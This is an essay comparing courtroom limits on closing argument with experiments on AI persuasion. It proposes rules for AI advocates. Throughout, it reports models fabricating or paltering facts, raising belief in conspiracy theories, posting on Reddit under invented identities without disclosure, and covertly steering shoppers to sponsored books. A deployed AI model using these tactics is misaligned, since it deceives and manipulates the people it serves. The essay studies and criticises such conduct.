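### The New York avatar

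The Daily Beast's *Dead Victim Brought Back by AI to Forgive His Killer in Court* contrasts the Arizona video with one that a New York appeals court had stopped a few weeks earlier. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, had permission to play a recorded argument. A young man appeared on the screen and began to address the five judges. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether the man was Dewald's lawyer, and Dewald answered that he had generated the figure and it wasn't a real person. She told him he should have said so when he applied to show the video, and had it switched off. Dewald then argued the appeal himself.

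The judges objected to being surprised and did not rule on AI avatars. The avatar was much less of a threat to a fair decision than the Pelkey video. It presented legal argument, which judges can check against the record and the law no matter who delivers it, and it did not claim any knowledge of the facts. The judges did not know who was addressing them, but Dewald could have told them in a sentence beforehand. The Pelkey video began with such a disclosure, and Lang still heard it as Pelkey forgiving his killer.

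## Which persuasive techniques do AI systems use on people, and which work?

Researchers have tested AI systems that write their own messages, which the software behind the Pelkey video did not do. In most of these experiments, a person rates a statement from 0 to 100, exchanges written messages for about ten minutes with an AI model instructed to change the rating, and then rates the statement again. A comparison group skips this conversation or chats about something neutral.

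The models have mostly argued about politics, but several of their techniques resemble what courts forbid in closing argument. The best-tested technique, stating a large number of facts, is close to unsworn testimony because the listener usually has only the model's word for them.

### Many facts, quickly

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments, which paired 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom with 19 models that argued about 707 political issues. Each model received one of eight instructions at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as it could. Others were to tell stories, to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, or to supply facts and evidence.

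The prompt asking for facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the simple request to be persuasive. Recasting the issue in moral terms did worse than the simple request. Models also tended to be more persuasive when they made more fact-checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

AI models can produce such claims much faster than people can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to research them. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54.

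The debaters then practised against the AI, which narrowed the gap only a little. But when the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the gap disappeared, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The researchers assigned this limit at random, so the result is strong evidence that volume matters. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims caused the effect, since shorter messages also leave out explanations and examples. A judge who caps the length of closing arguments sets a similar limit for both sides.

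*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. The later debater experiments don't really conflict with this finding, because they gave the models a live conversation and a prompt that researchers already knew to be effective.

### Does persuasion cost accuracy?

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web access to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings of a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the facts prompt, which persuaded best, also made some models much less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate with that prompt and 78 per cent with other prompts.

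Other changes to the models had more mixed results:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts which will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training a model on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | No significant change | +4.9 |
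| Telling a model to use fabricated information | No significant change | −2.5 |

The more persuasive versions were often, but not always, less accurate. Among open models that the researchers trained the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

The figures don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. The instruction to fabricate is a weak test of this, because it made the model only slightly less accurate. In the debater experiments, which provide better evidence, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and listeners could hardly tell them apart. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

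### Misleading people with true facts

An AI model can also mislead without saying anything false. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o, which had permission to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against it.

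The researchers then told the model to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23 to 6 per cent, and it raised belief by 4.6 points, less than before. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. The rule, which was much like the ban on invented facts in closing argument, gave the truth an advantage, partly because under it the model sometimes refused to argue for a theory or ended up arguing against it.

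Belief still rose, because the model could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, a tactic psychologists call paltering. A defence lawyer could exploit an excluded confession in the same way.

In a further experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. Claude had the largest effect even though a smaller share of its claims were false (41 per cent, compared with more than 80 per cent for the other two). GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief by 14 points.

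Costello and colleagues also tested a correction. They told people that the model had misled them, then had an AI rebut the false claims one by one in another conversation. Belief fell below its original level. Like the better curative instructions, the correction identified the false claims and gave reasons to reject them. But it was also a second persuasive conversation, which goes much further than telling people to disregard the first, and a judge can't hold a private conversation with each juror.

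### Invented identities on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers ran accounts that posted replies without disclosing that AI had written them.

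*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports in its abstract that AI replies based only on the original post earned deltas 17 per cent of the time. The rate was 18 per cent when the model also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, and 9 per cent for a model trained on past winning replies. Human replies earned deltas about 3 per cent of the time.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI replies and found that 43 per cent claimed an invented social, professional or personal identity. Some accounts claimed professional authority or described personal trauma, and one reply included the words "I work in tech".

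The Reddit accounts argued from the personal experience of people who did not exist, which gave their arguments unearned authority. In a closing argument, this would be an unusual kind of unsworn testimony, because a lawyer who invents a fact about the case still speaks openly as a lawyer. The Pelkey video had a similar fault, though it disclosed the use of AI.

Nobody knows how much the invented identities helped, because the researchers did not assign them at random. About three-quarters of the replies also cited outside sources, such as laws or research reports, which may have persuaded people more than the identities did. The comparison with human users is also loose, because an AI judge picked each reply from 16 drafts and the success rates cover only 478 of 1,061 posts. The researchers left out posts that had since disappeared from the forum.

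The experiment drew heavy criticism because forum users had not consented to it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the lead researcher had received a warning.

### Arguments made for one listener

Knowing about the author made almost no difference in the Reddit results, which give little support to the common fear that AI systems persuade mainly by tailoring arguments to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation in 2025 and gained less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

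Tailoring arguments to the individual may still help in some settings, though most of the power of AI persuasion doesn't seem to depend on it. In the experiment reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either a human or an AI model. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's summary, people changed their minds more when they debated a model that had personal information about them than when they debated a human, and the model's advantage shrank without that information.

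Courts have no general rule against tailoring, and a lawyer may choose examples that suit a particular jury. The closest technique they forbid is the golden rule argument. A model that knows a listener's age and politics could make golden rule arguments more precisely, but these experiments did not test whether it would do so or whether the arguments would work.

### Fear, guilt and attacks

Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested emotional pressure more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro to try to influence participants' views on public policy, investments or health supplements. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave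 it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

On public policy topics, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30 per cent of its replies when prompted to use such techniques, and in 9 per cent when not. On these topics, the prompting made no significant difference to how often the model changed people's views or got them to act. In some of the finance and health tests, the model was more effective when prompted to manipulate.

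People were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, the techniques closest to a lawyer's appeal to passion. They were more likely to come to agree when it maligned other people, which resembles a lawyer's personal attack. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a listener was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

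Emotion may matter more when the goal is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to support causes, including by signing real petitions. The second of the paper's two experiments compared eight prompts. The one that supplied facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 percentage points. A prompt that combined all the techniques raised the rate by 24 points. The prompt that aimed to arouse emotion had an effect on signing between these two, and did no better than one that helped people plan how they would sign.

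Jurors have to form a belief about what happened and then act on it by voting. The results on opinions are probably the better guide to jurors, because voting takes little effort once they have made up their minds, while many people who agree with a petition never make the effort to sign it.

### Advocates who look neutral

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a technique that lawyers may use freely. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from an online catalogue, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 27 per cent of people chose one. When the researchers also told it to promote them, 61 per cent did.

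The strongest predictor of success was how often the chatbot attached caveats and warnings to the other books, not its praise for the sponsored ones. Fewer than one in four people noticed any bias. In another version, people received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In that version, 56 per cent chose a sponsored book, not significantly lower than without the warning and labels.

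In court, criticizing the other side's case is ordinary advocacy. Jurors hear the other lawyer's reply, and they already know which side each lawyer represents, so the rules of closing argument have never needed to make lawyers disclose that they are advocates. People who use a shopping assistant may reasonably think it is working for them, so a one-sided comparison can mislead them even if every caveat is accurate. The results with labels suggest that disclosure alone may not be enough to protect them, although people might pay more attention to a label if more than the price of a cheap book were at stake.

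### Is emotion or a flood of claims the greater danger?

When AI systems try to change people's beliefs, the evidence suggests that unsupported claims are the greater danger. In the largest experiments, asking the AI to use facts was the most effective single instruction, and listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Explicit instructions to manipulate people did little to make the AI more persuasive on political questions. This fits Justice Powell's view in *Darden* that misstating evidence is especially serious.

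There is much less evidence on emotional appeals. Storytelling and moral reframing are mild compared with what prosecutors have said to juries, and none of these experiments had a model describe a murder victim's terror to someone deciding whether a defendant was guilty. In the *Brooks* experiments, a real prosecutor's mixture of fear, insults and personal opinion increased votes for a death sentence. The AI results are therefore a good reason to worry about models making large numbers of claims, but they don't justify dismissing concerns about appeals to passion.

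Fact-checkers in the experiments also applied a slightly different test from a judge's, because they asked whether a claim was true rather than whether the trial record supported it. The political conversations had no such record, so we can't tell from the accuracy scores how many of the models' claims would have been proper in a closing argument.

### How far the results are from a verdict

Most of these findings concern opinions on public policy, which have no correct answer. The listeners were paid volunteers who listened alone to one side and did not have to justify their answers. Jurors sit through the evidence, hear both lawyers and then have to persuade one another. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their debater study that human persuaders may do better against AI in face-to-face settings such as courtrooms, where rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more.

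When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This makes the results more worrying for trials than for elections, because jurors usually vote soon after closing arguments, leaving little time for the effect to fade.

Questions with a right answer are closer to a jury's task. The main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave people a quiz with two possible answers to each question and paid them for correct ones. A partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade, argued for one of the answers. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35 per cent when a person did. When the partner argued for the right answer, they chose it 89 per cent of the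 time with Claude and 85 per cent with a person.

Most people resisted the wrong answer, but Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when it was misleading people. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude succeeded by expressing more conviction than people did, which would make its technique similar to a lawyer telling a jury "I believe". The debater experiments are evidence against this as a general explanation, because the models in them used fewer emphatic words than their human opponents and were still more persuasive.

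In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI advocates on opposite sides than after hearing only one. When a single advocate agreed with what they already believed, their accuracy rose only from 60 to 61 per cent.

A more recent experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found that people's accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries rose from 41 to 58 per cent after an AI debate. It also reported that the benefit carried over to related topics, but that increase was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). The main result compares people's answers before and after the debate, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hearing two sides and how much from hearing any relevant information. Both debate experiments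 also used questions with known answers, while jurors often have to decide which of two witnesses to believe when nobody can look up the truth.

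## How do current definitions of AI manipulation compare with the courtroom rules?

Most laws, company policies and philosophical accounts define manipulation by what happens in people's minds, such as whether an influence escaped their notice or got around their reasoning. When Google DeepMind's researchers measured manipulation, they counted techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt. The courtroom rules are closer to the researchers' approach, because most of them name things a lawyer may not say.

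### The EU AI Act

The best-known legal definition is in the European Union's AI Act. *Article 5* bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only under further conditions. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if all these conditions are met.

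The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) found the same position in the European Commission's draft guidelines. This makes sense for AI models, because training can teach them persuasive tricks that nobody planned.

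The harm condition limits the ban much more. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes significant harm as "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or financial interests. The Act probably wouldn't cover the chatbot that secretly promoted certain e-books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment, because the wrong e-book would do a reader very little harm. This high threshold makes the Act a poor general definition of manipulation, though it is understandable in a law with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

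The Future of Privacy Forum describes the ban as aimed at influence that people don't notice. The recital also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist or are still deceived by. This addition is useful because Judge Lang knew that the Pelkey video was artificial and still credited the forgiveness to Pelkey.

In *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the European Commission tries to separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. According to DLA Piper's account of the draft, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative" under the guidelines.

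The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 without changing this definition. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had to end these practices by 2 December 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The new bans look more like courtroom rules than the ban on manipulation does, because they name a kind of output and don't require proof that anyone's judgement was impaired.

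### Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies define manipulation without requiring harm. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave, defines it as trying to influence someone "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments, while illegitimate ones include techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

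The constitution also says it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is trying to influence them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. This check should catch techniques that depend on secrecy, but it could miss some of the crudest appeals in the case law, such as when the prosecutors in *Darden* openly called the defendant an animal.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The current version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. Two of them bear most directly on manipulation. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as telling the truth about the model's knowledge, actions and doubts. The other is human agency, which models should support by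 helping people understand their situation and make their own choices.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the previous year's version, has a more concrete rule against trying to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older wording is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach.

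The words "of its own" matter a great deal for an AI advocate because it usually pursues somebody else's agenda. The 2025 version lets a developer instruct a model to argue against affirmative action and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It also permits most persuasion on request.

Anthropic makes a similar exception in Claude's constitution. A persuasive essay that a user requests is not dishonest, because both the user and Claude know that it doesn't directly express Claude's views. But the essay is often meant to persuade someone else. If a homeowner asks Claude to write a letter to an insurer, the employee who reads it may not know that an AI wrote it. Such cases fall under the constitution's principles on avoiding harm, which call for weighing harms against benefits. The courtroom rules are more useful here because courts wrote them for people who argue an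 assigned side.

### Scholarly definitions

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that it does. They define manipulation as covertly influencing a person's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves consider faulty. Under this account, a salesman who stirs up fear of a danger he knows to be trivial is manipulating his customer, even if the customer can see what he is doing.

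Noggle's account fits the courtroom better, since lawyers make most improper appeals openly. But the account depends on what the speaker considers faulty. Under this account, a prosecutor who sincerely thinks jurors should convict out of anger would not be manipulating them, although a judge would still stop the speech. It is also unclear what an AI model considers faulty, or whether it considers anything at all.

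Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI*, took a more practical approach to Article 5. They listed three subliminal and five manipulative techniques from psychology and behavioural economics, and described how AI systems might use each one. They also thought that Article 5 gave people too little protection, and proposed changes to its wording. Of these approaches, their list is closest to the courtroom rules, although it is based on known weaknesses in human judgement, whereas the courts started from what lawyers had said.

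| Definition | What makes influence manipulative | Is intent necessary? | Is harm necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Article 5* | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that impairs an informed decision | No, an effect is enough | Yes, significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Anthropic | Illegitimate means that bypass rational agency | Yes, or at least an attempt to influence | No |
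| OpenAI (2025 version) | Steering a user towards the model's own agenda | Yes, or something like it | No |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Yes | No |
| Noggle | Leading someone into a state the influencer considers faulty | Yes | No |
| Courtroom rules | A forbidden kind of statement | Usually not | Not for a remark to be improper, but usually for a new trial |

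### Why it helps to name the move

A lawyer can object to "I promise you she is honest" as soon as the other side says it. But to object that a remark bypassed the jurors' rational agency, the lawyer would need a theory of rational agency and some knowledge of what the jurors were thinking. A developer testing an AI model has the same difficulty. Two people reading a transcript will agree more often on whether the model claimed an invented identity than on whether it respected the user's autonomy.

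Courts also decide whether an argument was improper separately from whether it was prejudicial, while Article 5 includes both the technique and the harm in its definition. In DeepMind's tests on political topics, Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative techniques when prompted to, without becoming significantly more persuasive. A court would call these techniques improper whether or not they had done any harm. A developer should want to know about them even when they fail, because the same model may succeed with a more vulnerable person.

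The contrast is only partial, because *Viereck* refers to a remark's purpose and effect, and the *Henderson* test depends on how a remark would look to an informed observer. Lists of forbidden moves are also easy to evade. Lawyers learned to replace "I believe" with "I submit", and an AI model trained against a list of phrases might learn to make similar substitutions.

OpenAI seems to have noticed the resemblance to case law. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a written constitution that needs rulings to settle messy cases, and explains that its examples usually pair an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The case law has harder examples, because lawyers rarely appeal over easy cases. The judges in *Weatherspoon* disagreed about whether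 a prosecutor was vouching or just arguing from the evidence, and their disagreement clarifies the rule more than an obvious violation would.

### "Accurate and relevant" emotion

Anthropic's rule on emotion is close to the relevance test for juries. Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". Fletcher's prosecutor, who evoked a murder victim's terror, would meet both conditions. Viereck's prosecutor would fail on relevance for bringing up the war, and the lawyer in *Reber* would fail on accuracy for suggesting a disease that no evidence supported.

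Claude's constitution is clearer than the courts about appeals to self-interest. Claude may point to someone's interests when they are relevant to a choice, but may not use them to convince the person that something is true. For example, Claude may cite a driver's own safety as a reason to wear a seat belt. The Reptile method's promise of safer streets would break this rule, because a juror's safety is not evidence that a delivery driver was careless.

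Relevance is harder to judge outside a courtroom because no charge or jury instruction fixes the question. Suppose an AI advocate for an investment fund describes the misery of being poor in old age. That is relevant to whether someone should save, but not to whether this fund is better than another. The advocate could make almost any appeal relevant by choosing a broad enough question, so a better test would be whether the appeal bears on the particular claim it is used to support.

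An accurate and relevant appeal can still be out of proportion. A vivid description of a side effect that harms one patient in a million may be true in every detail and leave the reader far too frightened of the drug. Courts can weigh unfair prejudice against value as evidence, as the Texas court did with the *Titanic* montage. The constitution doesn't spell out a similar comparison. It forbids exploiting biases, which would help with the word "combative" in *Henderson*, but it doesn't say what Claude should do when an accurate and relevant statement also plays on a bias.

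### Translating the rules

No court, company or scholar appears to have proposed using the rules of closing argument to define AI manipulation, so only the reasons given for the following translation of those rules support it. It is meant for AI advocates, systems that argue for a conclusion to a person who must decide.

| Courtroom rule | Reason for it | Version for an AI advocate | Where the fit fails |
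|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals to passion or prejudice | Feelings unrelated to the issue can decide it | Do not arouse a feeling to support a claim that it has no bearing on | Often nobody has fixed the issue |
| No golden rule arguments | They give a neutral person a stake in the result | Do not ask someone who is judging other people's dispute to decide as if they were one of the parties | Many users are making their own choices and properly have a stake |
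| No vouching | Jurors may trust the speaker and stop checking the reasons | Do not offer your sincerity, authority or unseen knowledge as a reason to believe a claim | A tested level of confidence can be useful information |
| No unsworn testimony | Nobody can cross-examine the lawyer | State as fact only what a source open to the reader supports, and identify the source | There is no agreed record, and people often use AI to learn new facts |
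| No misstatements of the law | A false rule can produce a wrong verdict from true facts | Do not misstate the rule or standard that the reader has to apply | There may be no judge to supply the correct version |
| No comment on a defendant's silence | It penalises someone for using a right | Do not treat the use of a right to withhold information as proof against someone | Outside criminal trials, missing information is often fair evidence |
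| No personal attacks | They distract from the evidence | Criticise a claim or its support, not the character of the person behind it | A person's record or financial interest may be relevant |

The rule on unsworn testimony probably matters most, because AI models are good at persuading people by stating facts. It is also stricter than a duty to be truthful, because an AI advocate could break it by making a true claim that the reader had no way to check.

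The rule on silence transfers worst because it protects a specific constitutional right, and even American courts don't apply it everywhere. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court let a prison disciplinary board count an inmate's silence against him and noted that civil courts may do the same with a party's silence. If a builder refuses to show a customer any receipts, an AI advocate for the customer should be able to point that out.

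### Vouching and calibrated confidence

A court would not let a prosecutor tell jurors that he is 90 per cent sure a witness is telling the truth. Jurors can't check how often he is right when he feels that sure, and they may defer to him because of his office. The first problem may be solvable for an AI model, because researchers can check its earlier claims. If a model attached "90 per cent" to 1,000 claims and about 900 were true, researchers call it calibrated. Its next "90 per cent" is then informative, like a 90 per cent chance of rain from a forecaster with a good record.

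In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has. A flat ban on vouching would stop Claude from doing this and leave readers unable to tell its firm conclusions from its guesses.

But a model that is calibrated when it answers questions may not stay calibrated when it is told to win an argument. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's apparent conviction may have helped it argue for wrong answers. One test would be to have the same model argue each side from the same file. If it is 90 per cent sure that a pipe burst suddenly when it argues for the homeowner, and 90 per cent sure that the pipe leaked slowly when it argues for the insurer, the reader should ignore both figures. If it puts the chance of a sudden burst at 70 per cent in both roles, the figure at least doesn't depend on which side it was assigned. The figure could still be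 wrong, so the reader would also need the model's record on similar questions.

Even a sound confidence estimate can mislead a reviewer who counts the same evidence twice. For example, a reviewer may find a plumber's report convincing, then become more certain because the AI advocate is 70 per cent confident, even though the AI relied on the same report. The AI should therefore explain what its estimate is based on.

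Courts let expert witnesses give opinions if they take an oath and face questions about their methods and past mistakes. An AI advocate's confidence estimate should likewise be open to testing, and the advocate shouldn't use it to replace reasons. "I am certain" and "trust me" would remain forbidden. Prestige would also remain a problem, because people who think of AI as an expert on everything may give even a modest estimate too much weight.

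### An insurance claim

Suppose a pipe fails under a homeowner's kitchen sink and ruins the floor. Her policy covers sudden bursts but not gradual leaks. The file contains the policy, her statement, photographs and a plumber's report of a fresh split with no corrosion. It also has a note from the insurer's inspector about a dark stain on the cabinet, which might be from an older leak. The homeowner's AI advocate sends nine sentences to the insurer's human reviewer.

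| Sentence | Mark | Reason | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The policy covers sudden bursts but not gradual leaks." | Allowed | It states the rule correctly | |
| "The plumber found a fresh split and no corrosion, so the pipe probably burst suddenly." | Allowed | It is a reasonable inference from the file | |
| "The homeowner is 71 and has washed her dishes in the bath for three weeks." | Doubtful | It may bear on how urgent the claim is, but not on what caused the damage | |
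| "Imagine your own kitchen under water, and treat her as you would want to be treated." | Forbidden | It is a golden rule argument | "The photographs show water across the whole kitchen floor." |
| "I have studied thousands of claims, and I promise you this one is honest." | Forbidden | It is vouching, with a hint of unseen knowledge | "Her account of where the water came from matches the plumber's report." |
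| "Pipes of this make often split without warning." | Forbidden | Nothing in the file supports it | Delete it, or attach a source that the reviewer can check |
| "I put the chance of a sudden burst at 80 per cent." | Doubtful | Its value depends on the model's record and on whether the figure would change with its client | |
| "Your inspector mentions a stain, but he is paid to find excuses." | Forbidden | It attacks the inspector and leaves his evidence unanswered | "The inspector noted a stain but did not establish whether it was older than the burst." |
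| "Refuse this claim and you will have to live with what you did to her." | Forbidden | It uses guilt to settle a question about a pipe | "If the pipe burst suddenly, the policy covers the damage." |

The rewritten argument still favours the homeowner and keeps every legitimate point the forbidden sentences made. The reviewer can check each factual sentence against the file. The sentence about the dishes would be proper if the homeowner were also claiming temporary living costs, because her daily life would then be relevant to the reviewer's decision.

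The AI advocate could make the argument more misleading by leaving out the sentence about the stain. Everything else could still follow the courtroom rules, but a busy reviewer who relied on the argument might never learn of the best evidence against the claim.

### What the courtroom list misses

Courts generally let lawyers omit unfavourable evidence because the other lawyer can bring it up. An AI advocate often has no opponent, and experiments on conspiracy beliefs by Costello and colleagues showed that a model told to use only accurate arguments could still mislead people. The company documents address misleading omissions better than the case law does. Anthropic treats selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception, and the 2025 Model Spec counts deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying, although explicit instructions can override that rule.

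Personalised targeting is also missing from the list. A lawyer speaks to all the jurors at once, in public, and ethics rules forbid private conversations with them during the trial. An AI advocate can write separately to each member of a committee, stressing cost to one and safety to another, without any of them seeing what the others received. OpenAI's 2025 rules bar content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. They also bar the model from tailoring its political arguments to a user who asks for this, since anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Tailoring seems to add little persuasive power on average, so secrecy and inconsistency may be better reasons for a rule than effectiveness. If the committee members could all read everything the advocate wrote, they could easily catch it telling one member the opposite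 of what it told another.

Flattery causes little trouble in court, where lawyers routinely thank jurors for their attention. It may matter more in a private conversation, where an AI can adapt to each reply. An AI advocate could tell the insurance reviewer that only someone with her experience would see why the claim is valid. This gives her no evidence about the pipe but makes disagreeing slightly embarrassing. The 2025 Model Spec tells models not to flatter users or change a factual answer to suit their views.

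A closing argument also ends, usually within hours, and the jurors may never hear from the lawyer again. An AI companion may talk to the same person every day for a year and mention the same product or candidate in passing each time. No single message would break a rule that applies to each statement separately. Anthropic's constitution warns about people becoming unhealthily dependent on AI, and the 2025 Model Spec tells models not to undermine users' relationships with other people. Neither warning limits repetition, which a reviewer could detect only by reading the conversations together.

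The courtroom list also doesn't require lawyers to disclose whom they are arguing for, because jurors already know. An AI version would need to require this disclosure, even though labels made little difference in the e-book experiment.

### Where the bans go too far

The courtroom rules would forbid a lot of useful speech if they applied to every conversation with an AI system. For example, a system might ask a user who has quarrelled with a flatmate how they would feel in the flatmate's place. This question has the form of a golden rule argument, but the user, unlike a juror, doesn't have to be neutral, and seeing the other side may make them fairer.

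A ban on facts from outside the record would be worse, because people often consult an AI model to learn something new. The translated rule avoids this problem by requiring a source that the reader can check, rather than limiting the model to a fixed record. Even that requirement would be excessive for common knowledge, such as that water damages wooden floors.

Emotion is often relevant to choices about what to do. A charity's chatbot can properly arouse pity for people who lost their homes in an earthquake, because their suffering is the reason to give. A health assistant may frighten a smoker with accurate figures on lung cancer. "Send a message" arguments are improper when a jury is deciding guilt, but they are ordinary in political debates about a new law, because a law's effect on other people's behaviour is a good reason to pass or reject it.

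The ban on "I think" is the courtroom rule least worth applying to AI models, and it is hard to defend even in court. An AI model that never used the phrase could make its guesses sound like established facts.

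## Can the rules work without a judge, a trial record and an opposing lawyer?

Before closing arguments begin, a judge has settled what the jurors may know and what they have to decide. Someone talking to an AI advocate at home usually has neither limit, and no judge or opposing advocate to help.

### What a trial supplies

| Condition in a trial | Rules that depend on it most | What changes in an open conversation |
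|---|---|---|
| A closed record | The bans on unsworn testimony and on hinting at unseen information | Nobody has listed the admitted facts, so a checker can only ask whether some source supports a claim |
| A defined question | The bans on appeals to passion or prejudice and on misstating the law | The question can shift as people talk, and what is relevant shifts with it |
| An opponent who objects | All of them in practice, along with the freedom to leave out bad evidence | Nobody points out a violation or supplies what is missing |
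| A neutral judge | The ban on appeals to passion or prejudice, and every remedy | The developer, or the model itself, decides what is fair |
| An audience that may not do its own research | The ban on unsworn testimony | People can look things up, so an added fact does less harm if they do |

The golden rule ban depends mainly on something else, the jurors' duty to be neutral.

The lack of an opposing lawyer would probably weaken the rules most, because courts rely on that lawyer to notice most violations and to supply what the speaker left out.

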